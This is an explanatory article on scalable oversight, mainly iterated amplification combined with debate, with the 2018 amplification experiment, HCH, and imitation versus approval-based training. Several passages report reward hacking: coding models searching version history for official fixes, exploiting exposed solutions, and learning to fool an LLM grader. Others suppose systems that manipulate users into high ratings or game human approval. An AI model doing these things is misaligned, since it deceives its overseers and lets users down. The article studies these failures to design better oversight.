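# Iterated distillation and amplification with debate: training a model on amplified human answers and debate outcomes

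## Why train a model on answers that no human could give alone?

Iterated distillation and amplification trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system to answer questions that its trainers could not answer alone. A human answers questions with the help of copies of the system, the system learns to give the same answers unaided, and copies of the improved system then help the human with harder questions. In debate, another method for the same problem, two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and both systems learn from the result. Researchers count both methods as scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed combining them, so that a single system learns from both the assisted human's answers and the outcomes of debates. M stands for the model in training, and H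 for the human whose judgement the training should extend.

### Where a training signal comes from

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score on some measure of performance, called the training signal. Sometimes a short program can compute this signal. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the examples of scoring a game of Go and checking whether a set of numbers is in order. Most real tasks have no such program, so people have to provide the signal.

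People can train M by demonstrating a task, such as labelling photographs or steering a robotic gripper towards a block, which M then learns to imitate. They can also let M attempt the task and judge the result. Judging works for more tasks than demonstrating, because people can recognise many things they cannot produce. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. Few people could control its joints well enough to demonstrate one, but anyone can see whether the robot landed it.

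Both approaches assume that the task is small enough for a person to understand. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot perform such a task or understand enough of it to judge whether a machine performed it well. Outcomes such as economic growth may eventually show whether a policy worked, but a model that gets feedback only once every few years will learn very slowly.

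Those examples were hypothetical in 2018. Evaluators now routinely face the problem because AI agents (models that use software tools and act over many steps) leave records too long to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one run in which an agent had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The agent handed work to sub-agents 79 times. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and 89% of them were in the delegated work. At about three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute for forty hours a week would need roughly sixteen weeks to read it all.

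Judging only the finished paper would be much quicker, but a polished manuscript can hide invented data or a basic misunderstanding. The step that matters most may also be tiny. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 500 small changes to software projects, each of which alters a documented behaviour while the project's existing tests still pass. In one example, a scoring program that should accept only exact matches instead accepts answers of similar meaning. This changes what every later score means without causing a visible failure.

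Demonstration works no better here. The brief in the *Transect* case came from a real, unpublished paper, so people had done the task once, but they could hardly do it thousands of times to give a model examples to copy.

A second model could do the reading, but a human who relies on it needs some reason to believe it, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Pilditch and colleagues, who build a tool of this sort, warn that a judging model produces still more text to interpret and that its errors can be difficult to verify.

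### Imitation, reward and self-play

The two human signals correspond roughly to two families of training method. In imitation learning, M learns to produce what a person would have produced in the same situation. For example, it can learn to answer emails from thousands of replies written by an experienced assistant. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the consequences in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a 2018 summary of Paul Christiano's research. Keeping a model within the range of known human behaviour considerably reduces, but does not remove, the risk that it will do something its trainers would not want. It also severely limits what the model can achieve, since even a perfect imitation of the assistant would be no better than the assistant.

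Reinforcement learning removes that limit. M tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that preceded a high reward. The backflipping robot can start by flailing and eventually land cleanly, although nobody told it which joints to move. Similarly, a personal assistant rewarded for its client's satisfaction might discover ways of organising the client's affairs that no human assistant has thought of.

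A system trained to maximise reported satisfaction might also get high ratings without providing good service. Christiano and colleagues note that it could keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly. This is possible because reported satisfaction is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the trainers care about. Raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is computed, instead of doing the task better, is called reward hacking.

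Reward hacking is a familiar problem in training coding models, where the reward usually depends on whether a program passes a set of tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that on hard problems leading models often obtain the answer instead of deriving it. Gui then removed every way the answer could leak. Nearly every model still went looking for it, for example by searching a project's version history for the official fix, and these attempts clustered on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to earlier training environments that did leak, where the models had learned the shortcut. *Maco-RL* (2026) shows how training could teach it. In one early training run, models exploited exposed solutions in 12.33% of all their attempts at one family of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior precedes reward,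 so those rewarded attempts encouraged the models to keep exploiting exposed solutions.

Engineers can close a leak of that kind once they notice it, as the *Maco-RL* team did, but a fallible judge is harder to fix. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) studies training in which one language model grades another. It finds that the model in training learns to exploit systematic errors in its grader, so its reward rises while its accuracy falls. The problem is worse when the grader is the weaker model. In a companion post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will exploit that source's flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. If this hypothesis is right, it applies to human graders too.

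That "something else" could be an opponent. In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, reached superhuman strength through self-play. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and a trick stops winning once the opponent learns to counter it. Self-play requires a game whose winner somebody can identify. The rules of Go make this possible even for a novice, who can count the score at the end without being able to assess a master's moves.

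### Two proposals for extending human judgement

Paul Christiano's proposal grew out of essays he published from the mid-2010s onwards, and Cotra's summary named it iterated distillation and amplification. It keeps the human demonstrator but lets the demonstrator consult M. In OpenAI's example, the task is to defend a collection of servers and routers, and the human divides it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Copies of M work on these smaller questions, and the human combines their answers into a reply. Amplification turns M into this more capable combination of human and copies, written Amp(M). Distillation trains M to give Amp(M)'s answers in one pass. Repeating the two steps should let M answer steadily larger questions, while the standard for a good answer still comes from how a human divides the questions and combines the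 answers. Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, which used its neural network to guide a slow search for good moves and then trained the network to predict what the search would choose.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei published their proposal for debate in 2018, after arriving at the idea while trying to understand amplification better. Debate keeps the human judge, but one copy of M defends an answer and another attacks it, until the argument narrows to a point the judge can settle. The judge doesn't have to survey the whole subject, just as the novice at the Go board doesn't have to know why each move was good. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

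There are good reasons to use both amplification and debate. In amplification, Amp(M) writes a complete answer to every question for M to copy, so M does not have to find a good one by trial and error. But the human has to find the right subquestions, and the basic procedure does not reward anyone for noticing that the human asked the wrong ones or that a copy of M gave a plausible but false reply. Such a mistake passes into Amp(M)'s answer, and M learns to reproduce it.

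Debaters win by finding the mistake, and the human doesn't have to split up the question. According to *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, the human in a debate has at most to decide whether a proposed way of splitting the question is valid. This matters most when a question has many potentially relevant parts and only one contains the flaw. But a verdict on a whole debate gives little information about which sentences were good, and training on verdicts rewards a debater for whatever persuades the judge, true or not. Training the model to copy human answers as well might limit that tendency.

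Irving and colleagues had already noted that debate and amplification could borrow from each other. Debaters could train partly on human-provided statements, and the part of an amplification system that asks subquestions could train as an adversary, rewarded for exposing inconsistencies. Hubinger's combined procedure applies the same idea by training M on both human answers and debate results.

### Outer and inner alignment

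A better training signal solves only part of the problem. Two terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) help identify which part. The first, outer alignment, means that a model that scored perfectly on the training objective would be trying to do what its developers want. Rewarding a system for how much people like its answers fails this test, because the most pleasing answer gets the perfect score even if it is false. The coding models that fetched a ready-made fix exposed a fault of the same type, since they were rewarded when the tests passed, and a model can make tests pass without solving the problem.

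Inner alignment concerns whether the trained model is in fact pursuing the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze. A model is rewarded for reaching a door, and the door is red in every training maze. The model learns to reach the door reliably, but it may have learned to seek either doors or red things, since both goals earn the same reward in training. If it learned to seek red things, then in a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it will skilfully navigate to a red object instead of the door, even though the reward was correct throughout training.

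The same paper draws a looser analogy with evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes but has produced humans who place little explicit value on doing so and sometimes decide to have no children. The paper cautions against pressing the comparison hard. It also limits the inner problem, strictly speaking, to models that search for outputs that score well on some goal represented inside them. A trained network might be less like a human than like a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without pursuing any goal. In 2019, it was very poorly understood how often training produces models that search in this way.

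Amplification and debate are both proposals about the training signal, so they bear most directly on outer alignment. Refining the reward could not have helped in the maze, because the two goals were indistinguishable until the doors changed colour. Telling them apart earlier would have required more varied mazes or some way of looking inside the model.

Even as a remedy for the outer problem, both methods use a training signal that depends partly on M itself. The human who writes the answers M is trained on relies on M's replies to subquestions, and the human who judges a debate hears only what two copies of M present. Each round of training can build on the last if M is honest and competent, but if M has a blind spot or a goal of its own, that fault can enter the signal that trains its successor. This raises the question of when such a signal can be trusted.

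## How does one round of amplification and distillation work?

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues implemented amplification as a training procedure and tried it on five small computing puzzles. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller knew of no other implementation when they wrote *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2019). In this procedure, we can see exactly where M's own answers enter its training signal.

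### Recording, predicting and copying H's decisions

Each question comes with a context, a body of information that may be too large for H to take in. For example, the context could be a hundred-page design document, and the question could be which risks matter most in building the design. Without reading the document, H can ask for isolated facts, which the system looks up and returns correctly, and can put larger subquestions to M, which receives the whole context.

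To answer a question, H writes a subquestion, reads M's reply, writes another subquestion in light of that reply, and after a fixed number of these exchanges gives a final answer. A separate copy of M handles each subquestion, so H is the only link between them. Training then consists of four processes that run at the same time:

1. H answers sample questions with M's help, and the system records every subquestion, reply and final answer in a transcript.
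2. A second model, the human predictor H', learns from the transcripts to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what final answer H would give.
3. H' takes H's place and works through many more questions, with M still answering the subquestions. The system keeps each question together with its final answer.
4. M trains on these question-answer pairs, learning to go straight from the question to the answer.

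Producing the pairs is amplification, and training M on them is distillation.

H' saves human labour. M may need millions of examples, too many for people to produce by this slow route. H' has much less to learn than M, because it only has to reproduce how H breaks a question up and combines the replies, which may take the same few steps for a large question as for a small one. Christiano and colleagues expect this advantage to hold on realistic tasks too, because splitting up a question is strictly easier than answering it without M.

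H' has to keep training throughout, because H's decisions depend on M's replies, which change as M improves. M starts out answering at random, so the early transcripts mostly show how H responds to nonsense. If H' learned only from those, it would poorly predict what H does with good replies. H therefore keeps supplying new transcripts until the end.

M has a similar problem, since the answers it learns to copy change whenever M changes. To steady them, Christiano and colleagues used a running average of M's recent versions, rather than the latest version, to answer subquestions when producing training pairs. This made training more stable in early tests without slowing it much.

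### A worked example

One of the five puzzles concerns permutations. A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 8 sends each number to one of the eight, and never sends two numbers to the same place. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 2 to 6, 3 to 5, 4 to 7, 5 to 1, 6 to 8, 7 to 2 and 8 to 3. The expression σᵏ(x) means the result of applying σ to x k times. For instance, σ²(1) is 7, because σ sends 1 to 4 and 4 to 7.

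The permutation is the context, and the question is the value of σ¹³(1). H can look up a single step of σ but has to ask M about longer jumps. H splits every question with a halving rule:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Thirteen is twice six plus one, so H asks M for σ⁶(1). The correct reply is 3. H then asks for σ⁶(3), and the correct reply is 6. H looks up σ(6), finds 8, and gives 8 as the answer. M now has a training example that pairs this permutation and the question σ¹³(1) with the answer 8.

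M could help with the thirteen-step question only because it had already learned to make six-step jumps. It learned those from earlier examples in which H split six steps into two jumps of three. H worked out the three-step jumps from its own lookups alone. For example, 1 leads to 4, 4 to 7, and 7 to 2, so σ³(1) is 2. In each round, M can learn only the jumps that H can work out from its own lookups and the jumps M already knows.

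| Round | Powers of σ that M can learn | What H needs from M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | Nothing, since lookups are enough |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | Jumps of 2 or 3 steps |
| 3 | 8 to 15 | Jumps of 4 to 7 steps |
| 4 | 16 to 31 | Jumps of 8 to 15 steps |
| 5 | 32 to 63 | Jumps of 16 to 31 steps |

The rounds overlap because the four processes run continuously and questions of every size appear from the start, but their order still matters. If H asks for σ¹³(1) at the beginning of training, M answers the six-step questions at random, H combines those random numbers into a final answer, and M trains on the result. Nothing in the procedure flags that answer as wrong. M can't learn to answer thirteen-step questions until its six-step answers are reliable. The first correct answers come from the lookups, and each round roughly doubles the number of steps M can answer reliably. M also sees a new random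 permutation each time, so it has to learn how to follow any permutation rather than memorise one.

There is another reason to begin with easy questions, and it would apply even if the trainers had correct answers to the hard ones. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study a closely related puzzle, in which the model must apply k permutations it can see, alternating with k hidden ones it must infer. They consider a broad class of learning methods that is a standard stand-in for gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. They prove that a method in this class, if trained only on full k-step problems, needs either examples or computing time that grow exponentially with k. When the training data also include problems of one step, two steps, four steps and so on, the number of examples needed grows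 only polynomially, whether the short problems come first or all the lengths are mixed together. In a small test with 100,000 examples, a standard network learned the four-step problem from a mixture of one-, two- and four-step problems but failed to learn it from four-step problems alone.

### What happens to the decomposition

Once M can answer σ¹³(1) directly, it no longer needs the split into six and six. M trains only on the question and the final answer, not the transcript between them, so it doesn't have to work by halving. In the example above, σ passes through all eight numbers before returning to its starting point, so thirteen steps end in the same place as five. A model could use such patterns even though H never does. Christiano and colleagues regard this freedom as important because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as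 a whole. It also means that someone who knows how H divides questions may still not know how M answers them.

Discarding the decomposition also saves computation. Without distillation, Amp(M) would have to split each question all the way down to lookups. That would take 13 lookups for σ¹³(1) and 63 for a question about σ⁶³, and the number roughly doubles with each extra level of splitting. With distillation, H splits the question once and M answers each part in one pass. Evans and colleagues treat this as a key property of the method, since a full tree of subquestions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

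Distillation saves computation only if M can do in one pass what the tree does in many, and Evans and colleagues warn that this is not generally possible. In their example, multiplication, 8 × 17 splits easily into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, and repeated splitting can handle numbers of any length. But a small, simple network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in a single pass, even from correct products. Training on its own answers would normally make the task harder still.

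### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a short hand-coded program that split each question by fixed rules. They trained a separate model for each of five tasks.

| Task | Context | Question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation | Where does x end up after k steps? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | A list of definitions, such as x := f(y, z), and a table of values for f | What is the value of x? | 6,000 |
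| Union find | Several separate trees of linked points, each with one labelled point | Which label belongs to the tree containing x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | A network of points joined by one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | A function that gives each string of six binary digits the value −1, 0 or 1 | What do the values add up to over all strings that fit a partial pattern? | 10,000 |

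The problems started at size 8, such as a permutation of eight numbers, and grew to size 64. The size increased whenever M matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. H' and M produced those answers, so this threshold measured M's agreement with Amp(M), and the procedure needed no answer key even to decide when to increase the size.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models on the correct answers using ordinary supervised learning. Amplification performed nearly as well as these models on all five tasks, with at most a modest slowdown. OpenAI describes the goal as matching supervised learning with less information, not surpassing it.

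Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers for these tasks, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. Training M by amplification took somewhat more steps than supervised learning, and by the end each step could cover as many as 6,400 questions. Amplification needed far less outside information because H' and M produced the answers themselves, and H supplied only examples of how to split questions and combine answers.

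It's unclear how much of this saving would carry over to real tasks. H' could learn the puzzles' splitting rules quickly because they are short and perfectly regular. A person's way of dividing up a policy question is neither short nor regular, and Christiano and colleagues expect that realistic tasks would need many more calls to H. They suggest that predicting H might then take a high-quality language model, which was harder to get in 2018 than it is now.

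Amplification also used about twice as much computation per question. Each question-answer pair took three to ten calls to both M and H', and M then trained on the pair about ten times, so producing the pair took roughly as much computation as training on it. A second machine could produce pairs while M trained, which kept the elapsed time about the same. Training was about ten times faster when M processed each context once and then answered many questions about it.

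Throughout training, M was less accurate than Amp(M) on questions of the same size, as expected, since M was learning to copy it. Amp(M) was slightly less accurate than M was on questions one level smaller, because it needs several correct replies from M. If M gets 99% of its six-step jumps right and its errors are independent, Amp(M) will get about 98% of the thirteen-step questions right. M then learns from those slightly worse answers, so mistakes can build up from one round to the next unless M becomes nearly perfect at each size before larger questions depend on it. In the permutation task, Amp(M) was soon almost always right about two and three steps, where it did not need M, and accuracy on longer jumps came later.

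Christiano and colleagues acknowledge how much they simplified the experiment. A program played the part of H, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether people can split up interesting questions. All five tasks also have known solutions, which made accuracy easy to measure, but the method is meant for tasks where nobody can supply the answers.

The 2018 tasks also came with a ready-made range of training questions. M can help with a subquestion only if its training has covered questions of that kind, so training for questions about thirteen steps has to include questions about six and three steps as well. This is easy to arrange for permutations. Evans and colleagues note that each of the 2018 tasks breaks down into smaller versions of itself, which one specialised model can handle. A designer who starts from questions that people care about would have to anticipate the subquestions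 H might ask, and then the subquestions of those. For example, a question about whether to build a new railway line would lead to questions about construction costs, passenger numbers and noise, which have little in common.

### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

A similar loop had already produced strong game-playing programs. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls its version expert iteration and tests it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. As in AlphaGo Zero, a network guides a slow search and learns to predict the search's choices. The search, called the "expert", corresponds to amplification, and training the network, called the "apprentice", corresponds to distillation.

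The apprentice learned from a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, then won 87 of 162 games against that search without doing any searching itself, so distillation lost almost nothing in this case. When the apprentice guided the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one. The guidance made searching about twice as slow, but giving the unguided search twice as many simulations raised its win rate to only 56%.

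AlphaGo Zero started the loop from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a first run of about three days and 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. The network learned to copy the search and predict the winner. A larger version trained for forty days, after which the network alone had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and the full program with search had 5,185. With a gap of just 200 points, the stronger player wins about three games in four. The network's shortfall mattered less in real matches because AlphaGo Zero continued to search. In the 2018 amplification experiment, M had to answer alone at the end of training, although Evans and colleagues suggest bringing the decomposition back for harder questions.

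The most important difference between AlphaGo Zero and amplification is that a game has a score. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano presents AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for amplification. In the comments, a reader objects that every game of Go eventually has a winner, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Christiano agrees that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable, and adds that this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. A commenter also points out that even a game between two random players has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero gets useful information from the beginning. Amplification lacks this early signal because random replies to H's subquestions provide no comparable information.

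AlphaGo Zero uses the score only at the end of its training games, where the results keep correcting the network's estimates of who is ahead. Christiano's post describes the search as playing positions out to see who wins, but fig points out in *fig's shortform* that this is a mistake. The search stops partway through a game and relies on the network's estimate. So while AlphaGo Zero is choosing a move, it depends on its network much as H depends on M.

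In the 2018 experiment, the lookups and the hand-coded rules filled part of this role. The lookups and the rules for combining replies were always correct, so M learned from true answers whenever its replies to the subquestions were right. The experiment shows that the loop can be stable without a score under those conditions, but a human H could not be relied on to combine replies correctly every time.

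Later experiments suggest that a loop without such support works on some tasks and fails on others. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) train a small network to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The network then answers 17-digit problems, trains on its own answers, and continues one digit at a time until it can add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. This works without decomposition because the network is already reliable on problems slightly longer than any it has seen. On multiplication and on finding paths through mazes, errors accumulated and the method failed until Lee and colleagues filtered the answers by length or by majority vote before training on them.

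Most later methods that build on these ideas check answers against something outside the loop. AlphaProof (DeepMind, 2024), which combines a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm, writes mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean, so software can verify every step. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) builds training data from trees of subproblems, much like those in amplification, but verifies the solution to each one. It also tests each decomposition and keeps it only if the solved subproblems help a weaker model with the original problem. That test requires a reference answer to the original problem, which amplification was designed to work without.

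*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) comes closer to the conditions of 2018. A model proposes several solutions to questions that have no answer key, checks them itself in three stages, and trains on those it accepts. What counts as a good answer therefore depends only on the model's own judgement, since there is no H.

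## Why imitate the amplified human instead of maximising their approval?

The 2018 experiment used imitative amplification, which trains M to reproduce Amp(M)'s answers. It could instead have used approval-based amplification, in which the amplified human rates M's own answers and M is trained to give answers that earn high ratings. H consults copies of M in both methods, but a perfectly trained M would be a very different system in each.

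### The tree behind perfect imitation

Imitative amplification reduces the imitation loss, a measure of how far M's answer is from the amplified human's. The loss reaches zero when the two agree on every question Q:

M(Q) = Amp(M)(Q)

Mathematicians call such an M a fixed point of Amp, because amplification leaves it unchanged.

Suppose someone asks this M whether a town should repair its old bridge or replace it. M gives the answer H would give after consulting M about, say, how long a repair would last. M's reply to that subquestion is again the answer H would give after consulting M. If we replace every M with the human it imitates, only humans remain:

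```
H: Should the town repair its bridge or replace it?
├── H: How long would a repaired bridge last?
│   ├── H: How far has the rust spread?
│   └── H: How fast does this kind of rust spread?
└── H: What would each option cost over fifty years?
    ├── H: What would the repair and its upkeep cost?
    └── H: What would a new bridge and its upkeep cost?
```

Each H is the same person starting afresh, and each branch continues until an H can answer without help. Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

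The equation can have more than one solution. In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), the user cousin_it points out that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For instance, if H handles a hard question by putting the same question to M and passing on the reply, any answer satisfies the equation. The solution is unique when every chain of subquestions ends with a human who asks nothing further, as it did with the halving rule for permutations, because the answers at the bottom determine all those above them. After n rounds of perfect imitation, M would give the HCH answer to every question whose tree has at most n levels, so it would reach this solution from any starting point.

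*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) notes that M reaches HCH only with unlimited training data, model capacity and training time. M would have to predict H perfectly on every possible question, so any real M can only approximate HCH.

### What a perfect score would guarantee

Hubinger nevertheless thinks the limit is a good reason to prefer imitation. He calls a loss outer aligned at optimum if every model that achieves the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what we want. In symbols, a loss L has this property if, for every model M*,

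L(M*) = min L(M) implies that M* is trying to do what we want.

A loss fails the test if even one of its best-scoring models pursues something else. The word "trying" allows honest mistakes, so HCH could misjudge how fast rust spreads and still count as aligned.

One commenter objected that no loss function can pass this test, because for any optimal model there is another that breaks into the computer it runs on, then gives exactly the same answers and so gets the same score. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which the model can act as part of its output.

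Hubinger cares about the minimum of the loss, even though no real model reaches it, because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises hard for it. A loss that works for today's models may reward something else when stronger models push it lower. If we know that the optimum is aligned, optimising harder at least leads towards an acceptable model. M could still go wrong before reaching the minimum, for example by learning an easier goal that usually produces the same answers.

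Imitation does well on this test, in Hubinger's view, because its optimum consists of humans. Trainers can choose those humans, instruct them and reason about how they interact. Approval-based amplification instead trains M towards

M(Q) = the answer X that Amp(M) rates highest as an answer to Q.

One might expect this to produce the answer that HCH would rate highest. But the human who rates X also consults M, and M chooses its replies to that human for the ratings they will earn:

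```
M: picks the answer about the bridge that H will rate highest
└── H: rates it, after asking how long a repair would last
    └── M: picks the reply that H will rate highest
        └── H: rates it, after asking how far the rust has spread
            └── M: picks the reply that H will rate highest
```

Maximising approval produces a tree of humans interspersed with models trained to get high ratings from them. If a misleading answer can earn a high rating, training rewards it at every level, and the humans above will rely on it. Hubinger considers it extremely likely that models can game human approval, since people already do this to each other all the time. Kenton and colleagues trained models against a language-model judge, and the models learned to fool it.

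A possible fix is for H to write an answer first and then rate how close M's answer comes to it. Hubinger doubts that this would work, because a persuasive answer could still change H's mind about what counts as close. In imitative amplification, a fixed formula measures the distance, so a persuasive answer can't sway the measurement. Hubinger similarly worries that nobody knows what perfect play in a debate with a human judge would look like.

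### When M cannot match the amplified human

Christiano's main objection to imitation is about models that fall short of the optimum. His essay *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, describes a human teaching a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to succeed, but it can reproduce the human's failures almost exactly.

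The table compares three things the robot could do. Its last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In the direction used here, it is infinite whenever the robot does something the human never does.

| Robot's behaviour | Piles completed | Chance that robot and human do the same thing | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 0% | Infinite |
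| Stacks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in 5% | 95% | 0.25% | Infinite |
| Always fails | 0% | 5% | 4.3 bits |

The robot that always fails is the best imitator on both measures. But the trainers want a slow, successful stack, which the human never demonstrates.

Written answers can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Amp(M) always works through many subquestions and states exactly how much a new bridge would save, but M cannot do that calculation in one pass. M can still copy the form of the answer, so it will confidently state an exact figure that is only a guess. A rough estimate with a warning would be more useful to the town, but M does not learn to write one because Amp(M) never does.

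One commenter suggested using a better measure of distance. If a slow stack counts as close to a fast one, and a collapse as far from both, then the best imitator stacks slowly. This works for blocks, but text has no comparably good automatic measure of which differences matter. Asking H to judge them would make training depend on approval again.

Amplification makes the problem hard to avoid because Amp(M) is meant to be more capable than M. Christiano expects that M will never have enough capacity to imitate it exactly. Writing one word at a time may make imitation harder, since M must predict how Amp(M) would continue each half-finished answer, which can be harder than producing a good answer of its own.

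A demonstration shows what good behaviour looks like, but unlike a rating, it does not rank the attempts of a model that can't reproduce it. According to Wei Dai, who discussed these proposals with Christiano at length, this was a major reason Christiano moved towards approval-based training. Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on dividing up hard questions among people, also moved towards it, and *What we do and why* (2019), which Ought published, makes the same point.

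Ought also had practical reasons for switching, in March 2019, from asking participants to produce answers to asking them to compare answers. For example, rather than listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant would decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer. Comparing is often easier, and it lets trainers use an existing expert system without rebuilding its abilities from small steps. Ought had found that producing answers to interesting questions took extremely large trees, although the trees for comparing answers also grew large.

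These are good reasons to want a rating, but they do not show that M won't game it. Wei Dai reports that William Saunders, who worked at Ought, believed approval-based amplification could also be outer aligned but had not yet given a fuller argument for this.

### Humans who search for answers

Saunders (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, also questioned whether the two methods are really different, because the humans in an imitation tree may do anything they like, including search. H could try possible answers one by one, ask copies of M how good each one is, and give the best. Training M to copy H would then lead it towards the highest-rated answer. In reinforcement learning, M does the search instead. With unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both methods end with the answer that Amp(M) rates highest.

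In the comments, Wei Dai and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this isn't what imitation normally means. If H searches only a little, perhaps out of caution, a model that imitates H should do the same. Saunders replied that trainers could tell H to limit the search, but that this might make the system less capable, and someone would still have to work out which limits would be safe.

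Christiano gives an example of how easily a large search can arise. To break a cipher, H asks two copies of M for an attack, generates a third at random, and keeps the best of the three. Each copy imitates a human who did the same. A tree with n levels therefore compares 2ⁿ − 1 random attacks, which is more than a million at 20 levels, although no human looks at more than three. If one random attack in 100,000 looks excellent to H but is worthless, the tree will generate about ten of these, and one may beat every genuine attempt. Christiano considers this way of splitting the task as dangerous as reinforcement learning and would like to find alternatives.

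Christiano also argues that searching for the best-rated option is so useful that a competitive system will need to do it, so trainers will have to make the ratings robust anyway. Wei Dai replies that a search by H is still likely to be safer than one by a training algorithm, because H knows the particular question and can decide how many candidates to try and which kinds to avoid. Designers have to set the algorithm's limits in advance.

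Saunders later took a position between them. He would use imitation wherever H can solve a problem by splitting it into parts without a search, and approval only where H can't. Trainers can also restrict approval, for example by automatically rejecting any answer that is not a direct quotation from a human-written text.

### Is a large organisation of humans as safe as its members?

Hubinger's argument still requires the HCH tree itself to be safe, even without a search for high ratings. He is fairly confident that it would be, since the tree is "just a bunch of humans". A commenter replied that human society is also a bunch of humans, and it often does things that no single intelligent person would choose.

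Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation of humans more generally in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. If they are right, a good imitation of one person probably wouldn't cause extinction, but millions of imitations working together might still do something none of them would do alone.

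In an extreme case, each H could carry out one step of a computer program, such as checking whether two digits are both 1. Enough humans could together run any program this way, including a harmful one, without anyone in the tree understanding it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has used a similar example to argue that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Christiano says he doesn't rely on aligned parts always making an aligned system. He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, and he hopes to start with agents that lack them and combine those agents without adding new ones. Hubinger would tell the humans not to run arbitrary programs.

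The risk also depends on how much each human can see. Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) distinguishes two versions of H's role. In one, a high-bandwidth overseer can read any input for between fifteen minutes and a day. They can use common sense but might read a corrupting message, such as blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument, and pass it on. If a million humans in the tree each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of reading such a message, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

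A low-bandwidth overseer sees only messages from a limited set, which designers could check for attacks. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ would probably not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that range corresponds to phrases of roughly two to seven words. H can forward longer material without looking at it. Because the set is finite, designers could in principle record H's response to every message and replace H with a lookup table. Saunders concludes that if you doubt many copies of such a table could do a task, you should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

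The restriction prevents H from using knowledge that works only on a whole sentence or picture. Christiano thinks the tree could still recognise images by reducing large claims to smaller ones. The claim that a picture shows a cat might rest on the claim that the animal has pointy ears, which rests on lines meeting at a certain angle, and eventually on the colour of single pixels. But people recognise cats quite differently. As Saunders notes, they would first have to work out an explicit method of reasoning, and M would learn that method instead of learning to reason as humans do.

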